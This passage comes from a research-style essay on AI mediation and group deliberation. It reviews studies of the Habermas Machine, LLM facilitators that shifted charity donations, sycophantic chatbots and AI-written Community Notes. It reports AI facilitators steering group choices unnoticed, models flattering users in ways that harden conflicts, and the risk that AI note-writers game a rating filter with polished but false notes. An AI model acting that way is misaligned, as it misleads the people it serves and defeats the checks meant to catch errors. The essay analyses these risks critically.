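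The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their share of weight, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this held only on average, so the minority in a particular group may have had much less. They want voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every group, and their veto rule is meant to do this.

Evidence on whether writing first gives a party more influence is mixed. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The model summarized each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by about 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Order had no reliable effect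 on how much wording the summaries shared with each article or on how well the articles supported them. Ma used only automatic measures, so it isn't clear whether readers would have noticed any favoritism.

Zhu and colleagues, in their introduction, and Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, warn that summaries are sensitive to input order. But when Zhu and colleagues tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, they found no consistent advantage for early or late ones. Both can be true, because one comment in a thousand has little effect wherever it appears, while the first of three long articles may affect how the model summarizes the others. A mediator with two parties is closer to Ma's experiment. Its developers could have the model write two summaries, putting a different party first in each, and compare them.

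Designers often limit how much each person can contribute. Enríquez and colleagues describe platforms such as Pol.is that cap each user's contributions, and others that assign speaking turns automatically. These limits stop talkative people from crowding others out, but quiet people may still leave their turns unused. Other tools show a group how unevenly its members are speaking. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) notes that, even with these displays, a quiet person still has to say anything risky in public.

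AI can also help junior people disagree with senior ones. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members wrote an average of 709 characters with AI mediation, compared with 578 in the baseline condition, in about the same number of messages. However, individuals varied widely, senior members also wrote more with AI mediation, and writing more doesn't necessarily mean having more influence.

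### Being easier for the model to understand

The Habermas Machine counts its predictions of members' rankings as votes, so Tessler and colleagues compare a poor prediction to a confusing ballot. A ballot that confuses one group of voters more than another can change who wins.

Suppose that 55 of 100 people prefer statement X and 45 prefer statement Y. The model correctly predicts the votes of 95% of Y's supporters but only 70% of X's, perhaps because many X supporters write in a dialect that was rare in its training data. On average, it will predict about 41 votes for X and 59 for Y, so the less popular statement wins.

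| Accuracy for X's supporters | Accuracy for Y's supporters | Predicted votes for X | Predicted votes for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 55 | 45 |
| 70% | 95% | 41 | 59 |
| 70% | 70% | 52 | 48 |

The model in the last row is the least accurate, but it picks the right winner on average because its mistakes affect both sides equally. A developer who reported only overall accuracy would prefer the model in the second row, which is right 81% of the time.

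These numbers are invented, and no one has directly tested whether a mediator's predictions disadvantage a particular group in this way. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which language models handled nonstandard English less well. They trained the Habermas Machine on data from 2,110 people in the UK, with people over 65 underrepresented. It worked as well for a representative sample as for the others, but that average could hide poor predictions for some members, and they call for tests on specific groups. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) found that the order in which a program received posts by different dialect groups changed how fairly its summary represented them. The summaries were equally well written in every order, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the writing.

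Choosing a larger model may not help. The Habermas Machine's small reward model predicted people's rankings better than a large general-purpose model of the time, because the researchers had trained it on people's actual choices. Tessler and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, asking people clarifying questions when the model's predictions are uncertain and splitting each person's vote according to the predicted probabilities. For example, if the model gives a 70% chance that someone prefers X to Y, X could get 0.7 of a vote and Y 0.3. If the probabilities are right on average, the fractions will add up to roughly the true totals. But a model that misreads a dialect may also be overconfident in its predictions.

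In the final vote, members can reject a statement that the model wrongly predicted they would like, but they can't choose one that it eliminated earlier.

### Overstating a position

If a mediator adds up people's ratings, anyone can gain influence by exaggerating. In the earlier example of a group split three to two, honest ratings gave the specific compromise 26 points and the vague statement 25. The two minority members preferred the vague statement, each rating it 5 and the compromise 4. If one of them instead rates the compromise 1, the compromise's total falls to 23 and the vague statement wins.

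The majority can do the same. If its three members give their own side's statement a 7 and every other statement a 1, their statement wins with 23 points. Once everyone exaggerates, the ratings show only each person's favorite, and the compromise loses.

Rankings limit this because they record the order of preferences, not their strength. A minority member who prefers the vague statement to the compromise can rank it higher, but they would also do that if they voted honestly.

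People can still lie about their order of preference. Suppose nine people rank three statements and the mediator uses the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

| Number of people | Honest ranking | False ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y |
| 4 | Y, X, Z | Y, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | |

If everyone is honest, X wins, because it beats Y by 5 to 4 and Z by 7 to 2. If the four people who prefer Y falsely put X last, X still beats Y and Y beats Z, but Z now beats X. The method resolves this circle by giving least weight to the narrowest victory, which is X's over Y, so Y wins. The trick is risky, because if X's three supporters also lie, by putting Y last, Z wins, although seven of the nine people like it least.

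Lying about a ranking takes more knowledge of the other voters than exaggerating a rating does. But in the Habermas Machine, people can also exaggerate in the opinions they write. The model uses these opinions to draft statements and predict votes, so someone who calls a small tax increase intolerable might shift both. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. They call for research on detecting insincere opinions and rewarding honest ones, but no one has directly tested how much people gain by exaggerating. People will try it when money is at stake, as did the weak players who claimed to be strong in the Columbia bargaining game.

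In a two-party dispute, the mediator can discourage exaggeration by giving each party a fixed number of points to divide among its goals. Hale and Gratch had sellers divide 100 points this way, although they did it to measure preferences, not to prevent lying. A seller who puts 90 points on the refund has only 10 left for the reviews and the apology, and the mediator may trade those two goals away.

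### How facilitators changed donations to charity

Steering is when a mediator shifts what a group decides, whether or not it intends to or anyone notices. Language models have leanings that might cause steering. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which models' answers reflected values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The test for steering in the Habermas Machine experiments found no significant effect, but two experiments at Google DeepMind found that AI facilitators changed what groups decided.

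In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 participants to help divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Participants worked in groups of three over three rounds, each with a different set of three charities. In every round, they privately divided a budget, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. The researchers gave more weight to groups whose members' final divisions were closer together, so people had a reason to agree even without a facilitator.

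In the first experiment, 204 people tried three models as facilitators: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same brief instructions to help the group agree on an exact split. In the second, 675 people had one round with no facilitator and two with Gemini, in random order. In one Gemini round, the model summarized the discussion. In the other, it stepped in when it detected problems such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons. Both sets of instructions required it to be neutral and not introduce its own ideas.

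The researchers measured consensus with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. They converted it to a score of 25 + 75α, limited to between 0 and 100.

| Second experiment, averages per round | No facilitator | Summarizing | Watching for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Members' messages | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
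| Members' words | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Variance in members' message counts | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither strategy raised consensus significantly. The typical group without a facilitator already ended with a perfect score, so there was little room for improvement. The charity task therefore provides little evidence on whether facilitators help groups that seriously disagree.

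The division of money among charities shifted in a way that the consensus scores don't show. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when Gemini watched for problems than when they had no facilitator, and 3.8 points less when it summarized. Each round had three charities, so the average share was 33%, and a drop of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

Parisi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and nine charities and two strategies gave them 18 chances to find a difference. The number of comparisons alone is not a good explanation for the shifts for this charity (*p* < .001). But three people who have just agreed on a split are not independent, and a test that counted them separately would overstate the certainty. In the first experiment, groups with Gemini gave relatively more to an animal welfare charity, but the researchers had to compare them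 with the unfacilitated groups in the second experiment.

It is also unclear whether Gemini was biased against the charity. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest instead that the facilitators often repeated a member's unusual proposal, which made it seem like the natural starting point. In one group, a member suggested giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for orphans, but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits and later asked whether everyone would be comfortable with 50, 50 and 0, which the group then chose. But Gemini had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small amount for the orphans, and the first member had already offered to move to 50 and 50, so the group might have reached the same result alone.

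If repetition causes the steering, telling a facilitator not to give opinions won't prevent it, because the facilitator can still choose whose proposal to repeat. It could instead list every member's latest proposal in random order, or list none. Researchers could test whether either approach works, and could swap the charities' names to check whether the facilitator favors particular charitable causes.

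Participation was as uneven with a facilitator as without one. When Gemini monitored for problems, it detected uneven participation 277 times and invited quieter members to speak in 251 of those cases, with no measurable effect. Prompting quiet members had seemed more useful in the hiring and city tasks, perhaps because they held facts the others lacked. But participation in the charity groups was fairly even to begin with. Each member sent about five messages per round, and with a variance of 2.2, members typically differed from their group's average by only one or two messages.

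The facilitator was often the most active participant. When it summarized, Gemini wrote more words than all three members combined. In the first experiment, which had looser instructions, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote about five or six times as many words as the members combined. Participants liked Claude least, although it wrote the least and left the members the most room to talk.

In the second experiment, people preferred having a facilitator. When they explained why, 196 comments across the two strategies mentioned inclusion, such as making sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because participation had not become more equal. That phrase overstates the evidence, since the comments came from people who had already chosen a facilitated round as their favorite, and ratings of feeling heard were slightly lower with a facilitator. People can also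 reasonably feel included when someone acknowledges their point, even if they don't speak more often. Parisi and colleagues also report greater trust in the facilitated process, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust.

It seems clear that people's preferences did not indicate whether a facilitator had influenced the result. To detect steering, an organization needs to compare facilitated groups with groups that have no facilitator, and to look at what the groups decide as well as how closely they agree.

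A total score can also hide who benefited in a dispute between two parties. In the jersey experiment, sellers scored more points with the AI mediator than with a human one when the two sides had more room for useful trades (*p* = .04), while the effect on joint points narrowly missed significance. This is a good reason to report each side's result separately, though it doesn't mean that the buyers lost.

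### When one party asks an AI first

An AI can also influence a mediation that has no AI mediator. Before the talks, the jersey buyer might describe the dispute to a chatbot and ask who is right. The chatbot gets only the buyer's account. It may also be sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with the user, partly because developers train models on responses that people like.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model were significantly less willing to repair the conflict. One reason may be that its replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view (*p* < .001 for each). Yet people rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

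People may also not notice when advice is one-sided. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions. Sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

This matters for settlement because parties who are both too optimistic may have no terms they can agree on. Suppose a court is equally likely to award a claimant 100 or nothing, and each side would spend 10 on the case. If both sides know the odds, the claimant should accept anything above 40, the average award of 50 minus the claimant's costs. The other side should pay anything up to 60, so they can settle anywhere in between.

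Now suppose that each side asks its own chatbot and comes away 15 percentage points more confident. The claimant expects to win 65% of the time and wants at least 55. The other side thinks the claimant will win only 35% of the time and won't pay more than 45. Now no settlement is acceptable to both. In general, if *p* is the claimant's estimate of the chance of winning, *q* is the other side's estimate of that same chance, and *V* is the award, they can settle only if

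(*p* − *q*) × *V* ≤ the two sides' combined costs of going to court.

In this case, a mediator aiming for agreement also needs accuracy, because correcting either side's estimate makes a settlement possible again. But if only one party has used a chatbot, overconfidence may get that party a better deal from an opponent anxious to settle. With the same numbers, a claimant who wants at least 55 can still settle with someone willing to pay up to 60, but only at the top of the original range.

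Lawyers and mediators have begun to complain about clients who arrive with advice from AI. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* reports attorneys' view that this advice makes cases harder to resolve by giving clients unrealistic expectations, irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and reasons to doubt their own lawyers. In Britain, Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports a similar warning about divorce decisions. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) covers a report published that November warning that litigants' use of AI could undermine efforts to calm family disputes.

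Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, cites a survey by the legal software company Clio in which 46% of US adults said they would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Davies, a lawyer, describes clients who send 20 pages of AI research when they have one question. A chatbot might encourage someone charged in Kansas by citing a ruling from Tennessee. It can also describe the law correctly and still mislead if the user leaves something out. If a business owner asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a contract, the chatbot might find the right paragraph but miss what she told the supplier about the delay.

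These reports show what worries professionals, but they don't measure how often AI advice prevents a settlement. Lawyers remember the clients who argued with them, and may never hear from people whom a chatbot persuaded to drop a weak claim. They also benefit when clients rely on lawyers. Clients were overconfident before AI, so to measure its effect, researchers would need to compare similar disputes in which the parties did and didn't use it.

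*More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) describes lawyers asking about clients' use of AI at the start of a case. As a simple remedy, a mediator could likewise ask each party in private what they have told a chatbot and what it has told them. The party could then ask the chatbot the same question from the other side's point of view. If it agrees with the buyer and also with someone posing as the seller, the buyer has learned not to rely on either answer. Assistants could also do some of this without being asked, much as Bergen and Kraus instructed one version of the system to question whether people's hopes were realistic.

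## Records of mediation in use, by people and by AI

Most of the experiments described so far ended when people had signed, voted or left. Courts and governments keep records for months or years afterward, which can show whether a settlement lasted. A settlement can last without being accurate or fair, since a tenant may keep paying a debt she never owed. But when a settlement fails, somebody has often misjudged what the parties wanted, what they could afford, or how they would behave after mediation.

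### Peace agreements reached under pressure

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without peace?*, studied international crises between 1918 and 2001 and argued that mediation at first helps governments find terms that both will accept. Later, as the mediator loses influence and the parties' demands change, the agreement can prove less durable than one they would have reached without help.

Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, blames leverage, the threats and rewards some mediators use to move talks forward. Suppose a government values peace on the proposed terms at 40 and continued fighting at 50. If the mediator adds aid worth 20, the government signs. When the aid stops, fighting is the better option again, even though nobody lied or misunderstood anything.

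Beardsley's starkest example is Rwanda. In 1993 outside mediators pressed the parties to its civil war into signing the Arusha Accords, and promised a peacekeeping force to protect the deal. The force was slow to arrive and weaker than expected. Hutu extremists, whom the negotiators had left out of the talks, used the opening to gain dominance, and the genocide followed in 1994. By contrast, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no leverage when he mediated between Indonesia and rebels in the province of Aceh. He could only help two sides that were already moving toward peace after the 2004 tsunami and Indonesian military gains. Beardsley thinks such agreements are more likely to sustain themselves but harder to get.

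Beardsley would still have mediators use pressure, but only to stop mass bloodshed, and he would accept a less stable peace as a result. In Bosnia, earlier mediators without much leverage had failed to stop the war. It ended after NATO bombed Serbian positions and the American envoy Richard Holbrooke pushed for the Dayton Accords.

Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) compared mediators' styles in crises from the same period. Mediators who used pressure did most to raise the chance of a formal agreement, while those who mainly helped the parties communicate did most to reduce tension in the long run. Judging these mediators only by whether the parties signed an agreement would therefore undervalue the second group.

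The company that runs an AI mediator may have leverage over the parties. If an online marketplace freezes the seller's account until the jersey dispute is over, the seller has a reason to sign an agreement, but that reason disappears once the account reopens.

### Which disputes get a mediator

Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because nobody assigns mediators to wars at random. Suppose mediators make no difference, and peace lasts in 80% of easy disputes and 40% of hard ones. If mediators mostly enter the hard ones, they will seem to do harm.

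| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | Share in which peace lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mediator | 20 | 80 | 48% |
| Without a mediator | 80 | 20 | 72% |

If mediators mostly took the easy disputes instead, the percentages would switch places and the same useless mediators would look very effective.

*Politics by Means Other than War* (Beardsley, 2006) gives two cases in which the outcome could mislead people about the mediator's skill. Conditions already favored peace between Egypt and Israel when President Carter mediated at Camp David in 1978, though many people credit his mediation with achieving it. Both countries had learned from five wars how damaging fighting was, Egypt's president had visited Jerusalem the year before, and neither government wanted to alienate the United States. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, one mediator after another failed between 1998 and 2002, but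 almost any mediator would have struggled because seven states and several rebel groups were in the war.

Governments may also accept a mediator just to stall. When Beardsley accounted for why disputes get mediators in his statistical models, factors that had seemed irrelevant, such as the type of mediator and the balance of power, mattered. He also found that mediation helps resolve disputes peacefully, which is compatible with his later finding that some of these resolutions don't last. His correction depends on having understood why mediators get involved, but making no correction would be worse.

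Mediators also choose their techniques to suit the dispute. A mediator may separate two people because they are shouting, and if their settlement later fails, the hostility may be more to blame than the separation.

### Small claims in Maryland

Maryland's District Court offers people free mediation on the day of their small-claims trial. Mediators volunteer only on some days, which gives researchers a fairly good comparison. *What Difference Does ADR Make?*, by Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, compares cases from days when a mediator was in court with similar cases from days when there was none. The ADR (alternative dispute resolution) was mediation in 88% of the sessions and a settlement conference, in which the neutral person may recommend terms, in the other 12%.

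The researchers checked whether anyone had gone back to court within a year to enforce or challenge the result, for example by asking for part of a debtor's wages. They estimated a 21% chance of this for cases that settled in mediation and 42% for all the others. Mediation may not be the cause of this difference, because the volunteers' schedule affected who could have a mediator but not who settled, and people who settle may be the ones who would have paid anyway. Cases that the parties settled by themselves in the hallway did not differ reliably from the rest, but there were few of them.

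A fairer comparison is between everyone who had mediation and everyone who didn't, whether or not they settled. A few months later, people who had mediation reported a better relationship with the other party and were more likely to think the outcome was working. But the researchers reached only 166 of 402 people for this follow-up.

For the Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), trained observers sat in on 116 cases and coded what the mediators said. The researchers combined these codes into scores. Mediators scored high on eliciting if they asked the parties for solutions, summarized the ideas and asked how each would work. They scored high on offering if they gave opinions and promoted their own solutions. In most of the analyses, predicting what a court would decide also raised the offering score.

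| What the mediator did more of | Settlement that day | Satisfaction months later | Return to court within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting the parties' solutions | More likely | No reliable difference | Less likely |
| Offering opinions and solutions | No reliable difference | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Meeting the parties separately | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | More likely |

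A one-point rise in the eliciting score, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with about 65% lower odds of returning to court. Each additional tenth of the session that the parties spent apart was associated with almost 80% higher odds. But the researchers fitted 21 explanatory variables to only 97 cases, so the true effects could be much smaller than these estimates.

Eliciting is linked to settling partly because the observers counted handing the parties a written agreement as eliciting, which a mediator can do only after the parties have agreed. The link between eliciting and staying out of court is more convincing, because that analysis took into account whether the parties had settled.

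Nobody checked whether the mediators' opinions were accurate, so the results for offering opinions may not be evidence against mediators who put accuracy first. The observers also counted personal anecdotes, praise for both parties and finishing someone's sentence as opinions. Questions about facts lowered a mediator's score on both eliciting and offering. The study therefore can't show what happens when a mediator first establishes the facts and then lets the parties propose terms.

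Separate meetings had the worst results. The more time people spent in them, the more often they said that the mediator had pressured them, controlled the outcome or kept important topics from coming up. The Administrative Office of the Courts attributes this to the meetings themselves, because the researchers had adjusted for earlier calls to the police and for people's attitudes and behavior. That seems too confident, since a mediator may separate people after noticing trouble that the observers had no code for. RSI, an organization that promotes court mediation, reports the same general pattern in Maryland's research on family mediation. Seeing it in a second type of case makes coincidence less likely, but mediators in family cases may also separate the angriest couples.

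On the day of the mediation, people who settled were happier with the outcome than people who didn't, but the researchers found no reliable difference a few months later. Most developers evaluate AI mediators with a survey at the end of a session, which would have shown only the first result.

### Experts who agree on a test

Small-claims mediators rarely find out who was right, but scientists who disagree sometimes can if they agree on a test instead of a conclusion. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration. The opponents design a study or analysis together, decide in advance what each result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly, often with a neutral colleague's help.

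Kahneman did this himself in a dispute about money and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They published the result as *Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved* (2023).

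They suspected that Kahneman's earlier survey questions could detect unhappiness but couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. If so, the leveling-off should appear in Killingsworth's data only among the least happy people, and it did. For roughly the unhappiest fifth, happiness stopped rising once income reached about $100,000. For most people it kept rising, and for the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. These correlations don't show that a raise would make anyone happier, but they explain why the two studies disagreed.

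A mediator who wanted only agreement might have proposed, as a compromise, that happiness levels off at $150,000. Both scientists could have accepted this, but it would have been wrong for most people. Mellers could aim for accuracy because there was directly relevant data and neither scientist had much to lose beyond some pride.

People in ordinary disputes have more at stake, so it matters even more that they agree on the test before they know the result. Otherwise, whoever loses will find fault with the test. The jersey buyer and seller could agree on what an archived copy of the listing would mean for the refund before either looks for one.

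### Using agreement to filter for accuracy

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, uses agreement as a sign that a note is accurate. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X doesn't ask the raters about their politics. Its program works out from their past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and models each rating as

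*r* = μ + *g* + *h* + *xy*,

where μ is a baseline for all ratings and *g* is how generous the rater is. The rater's position on the main line of disagreement is *x*, and the note's is *y*. When both are on the same side, *xy* is positive and the program expects a higher rating. The remaining term, *h*, is how helpful the note is after allowing for people's tendency to favor their own side. A note generally needs an *h* of about 0.4 to appear.

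In an invented example, 90 raters from one side and 10 from the other judge two notes. All the raters are equally generous, μ is 0.2, and the two sides are at 1 and −1.

| Note | Larger side finds it helpful | Smaller side finds it helpful | All raters | *y* | *h* | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Bridging | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

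The one-sided note would win a simple vote, but X rejects it because almost all its support comes from people expected to like it. The real program also pulls scores toward zero when there are few ratings, and applies further checks.

As in a mediation, each side has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, but not for errors they share. X's method differs from the Habermas Machine in two ways that favor accuracy. X asks raters to judge whether a note is helpful and to consider things like the quality of its sources, whereas members of a Habermas Machine group say whether they personally agree. X also shows no note when its raters can't agree, much as the mediator in some of the formal models must be willing to quit.

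The notes that get through seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, checked 205 notes on this politically divisive subject and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But this result can't show how much of the accuracy is due to the filter, because the note writers may have been careful to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to check the rejected notes as well.

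The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analyzed 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025 and found that X had shown fewer than one in ten to the public. Some of the rest were surely bad, but many were accurate. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticized X, looked at 283 misleading posts about US elections for which volunteers had written accurate notes. On 209 of them, or 74%, X was not showing the note to all users. Requiring agreement therefore seems to keep out false notes but also many true ones, especially on the subjects people fight about most. That is reasonable for a label on a post, but a mediator who left out every fact that one party disliked would not be much use.

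AI may raise the number of notes that appear. In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Bakker and colleagues used a language model to merge the notes on a post into many new drafts. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicted how a varied group of raters would judge each draft and picked the best. People preferred these merged notes to the best existing ones about 75% of the time, though their preferences don't test accuracy. The method is much like that of DeepMind's 2022 system, which Bakker also led, but here the drafts start from notes with sources, so they can be checked against those sources.

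In July 2025, X began a pilot that lets outside developers' AI programs write Community Notes. People still rate these notes, and X applies the same standard to them as to notes by human writers. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), written by researchers including members of X's team, supports this division of labor. It also warns that a model that learns to write notes people rate as helpful may produce polished notes that are wrong, if helpfulness and accuracy are not perfectly correlated.

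This is a serious objection, because the filter works best when writers aren't trying to beat it. A human volunteer writes a few notes, but a program can write thousands, record which ones pass, and learn what satisfies both sides. The 97.5% accuracy rate might not hold for notes selected that way. X could guard against this by having fact-checkers regularly examine a random sample of AI-written notes and removing programs whose notes pass the raters but fail the check.

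### Online dispute systems

Courts and private companies were using software to settle disputes long before chatbots. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) describes what AI does in three such systems. SAMA, in India, analyzes case data, predicts outcomes and suggests resolutions. +Acordo, in Brazil, collects details of a claim and proposes a settlement based on preset parameters. Rechtwijzer, in the Netherlands, asked the parties for their positions and priorities, then identified points of agreement and recommended solutions. The paper doesn't report any measures of how well the three systems worked.

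Separating couples used Rechtwijzer, which the Dutch Legal Aid Board supported, to work out arrangements for their children, money and home. Unusually, an independent lawyer reviewed what they had agreed. Such a review can catch terms that are illegal or plainly lopsided, but not a bank account that one spouse has hidden from the other. The service closed in 2017 after attracting fewer users than it needed.

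Arbitration bodies have more reason to check accuracy, because they impose decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties submit entirely in writing. The system summarizes each party's claims and lets the parties correct the summary, which directly tests whether it represents them faithfully. It then drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. The association has promoted the service mainly as faster and cheaper. Its accuracy would be easier to judge with data on how often the human arbitrators change the drafts, and why.

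Mediated settlements seldom get a review like this, since the parties' consent is supposed to be enough. In the Maryland program, people who settled went back to the courtroom to record their agreement. Such records can show how many people settled, how long it took and who came back, but not whether a debt was real or whether someone unknowingly gave up a good claim. A person who never learns of the mistake has no reason to return to court, so these bad settlements count as successes.

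Human mediators also work in private, and the Maryland observers needed everyone's consent to be in the room. An AI mediator produces a transcript of every session, which makes its work much easier to check. With the parties' permission, an operator could give independent reviewers a random sample of transcripts and documents, and ask them whether the mediator said anything false and whether either party misunderstood the terms. It could also contact the parties a year later. When there are more disputes than the system can handle, assigning the AI mediator at random would remove the selection problem that makes the wars Beardsley studied so hard to compare.

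Reviewers would need to know the setting, though. In another study, Cho and colleagues asked 14 Wikipedia editors to read a dispute between other editors, summarize it, and then assess an AI summary of it. The editors identified 13 things a good summary should cover, including who was speaking, how reliable the sources were and whether anyone had broken the site's rules. The AI summaries often left out the things specific to Wikipedia, and someone who didn't know the site might not have noticed.

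### What professional mediators want from AI

The 21 mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted AI to help them, not replace them. Ten asked for live support such as note-taking and suggested questions. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one mediator said could take seven hours in a complicated case. Drafting is a good use of AI because the parties and their lawyers can check the text before signing. The mediator who gave the seven-hour figure also described a divorce case that reopened a year later because one spouse had not yet been able to review the agreement with a lawyer and wouldn't sign.

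Sixteen participants wanted AI to help with reality testing, in which a mediator asks whether a party's hopes are realistic. Sophie, a divorce mediator in the study, said people sometimes overestimate their position and think they would do better outside mediation. She felt she couldn't tell them so herself, but that an AI could give them a probability as a "second voice." This would let the mediator stay neutral, but it only works if the probability is roughly right, and a party who dislikes the number may still blame the mediator for using the AI.

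Another mediator, Lina, had a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixated on it, and the negotiation stalled. Even an accurate figure can have this effect. An AI that explained how a court would assess each part of the claim, without adding up a total, might inform the parties and leave them more room to bargain.

Garcia Ayala and colleagues also imagined three AI assistants and how each might fail. One would display the parties' positions on a screen and mark the range in which they could agree. They realized that a lawyer could manipulate it by making an extreme demand. The assistant would show the demand accurately, the range would shrink, and a bluff would look like a real limit. To fix the display, the mediator would have to exclude the demand, which would look like taking sides. This is a general problem with fidelity, because an accurate report of what people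 say they want can mislead a mediator about what they would accept.

The mediators disagreed about how far to go in preventing a bad settlement. Sophie thought pushing people toward an agreement was overstepping. Stephen described a husband who "wanted the wife on the street" and said he had worked on the man until the terms were fair.

Ana, a divorce mediator, described clients leaving abusive marriages who knowingly gave up things a court would have awarded them, because a long case would have kept them married longer. An AI that screened for abuse might stop such a mediation to protect the client, and so deny them the quickest way to end the marriage. A reviewer who compared the settlement with the likely court award would mark it as a failure unless someone had recorded why the client accepted it.
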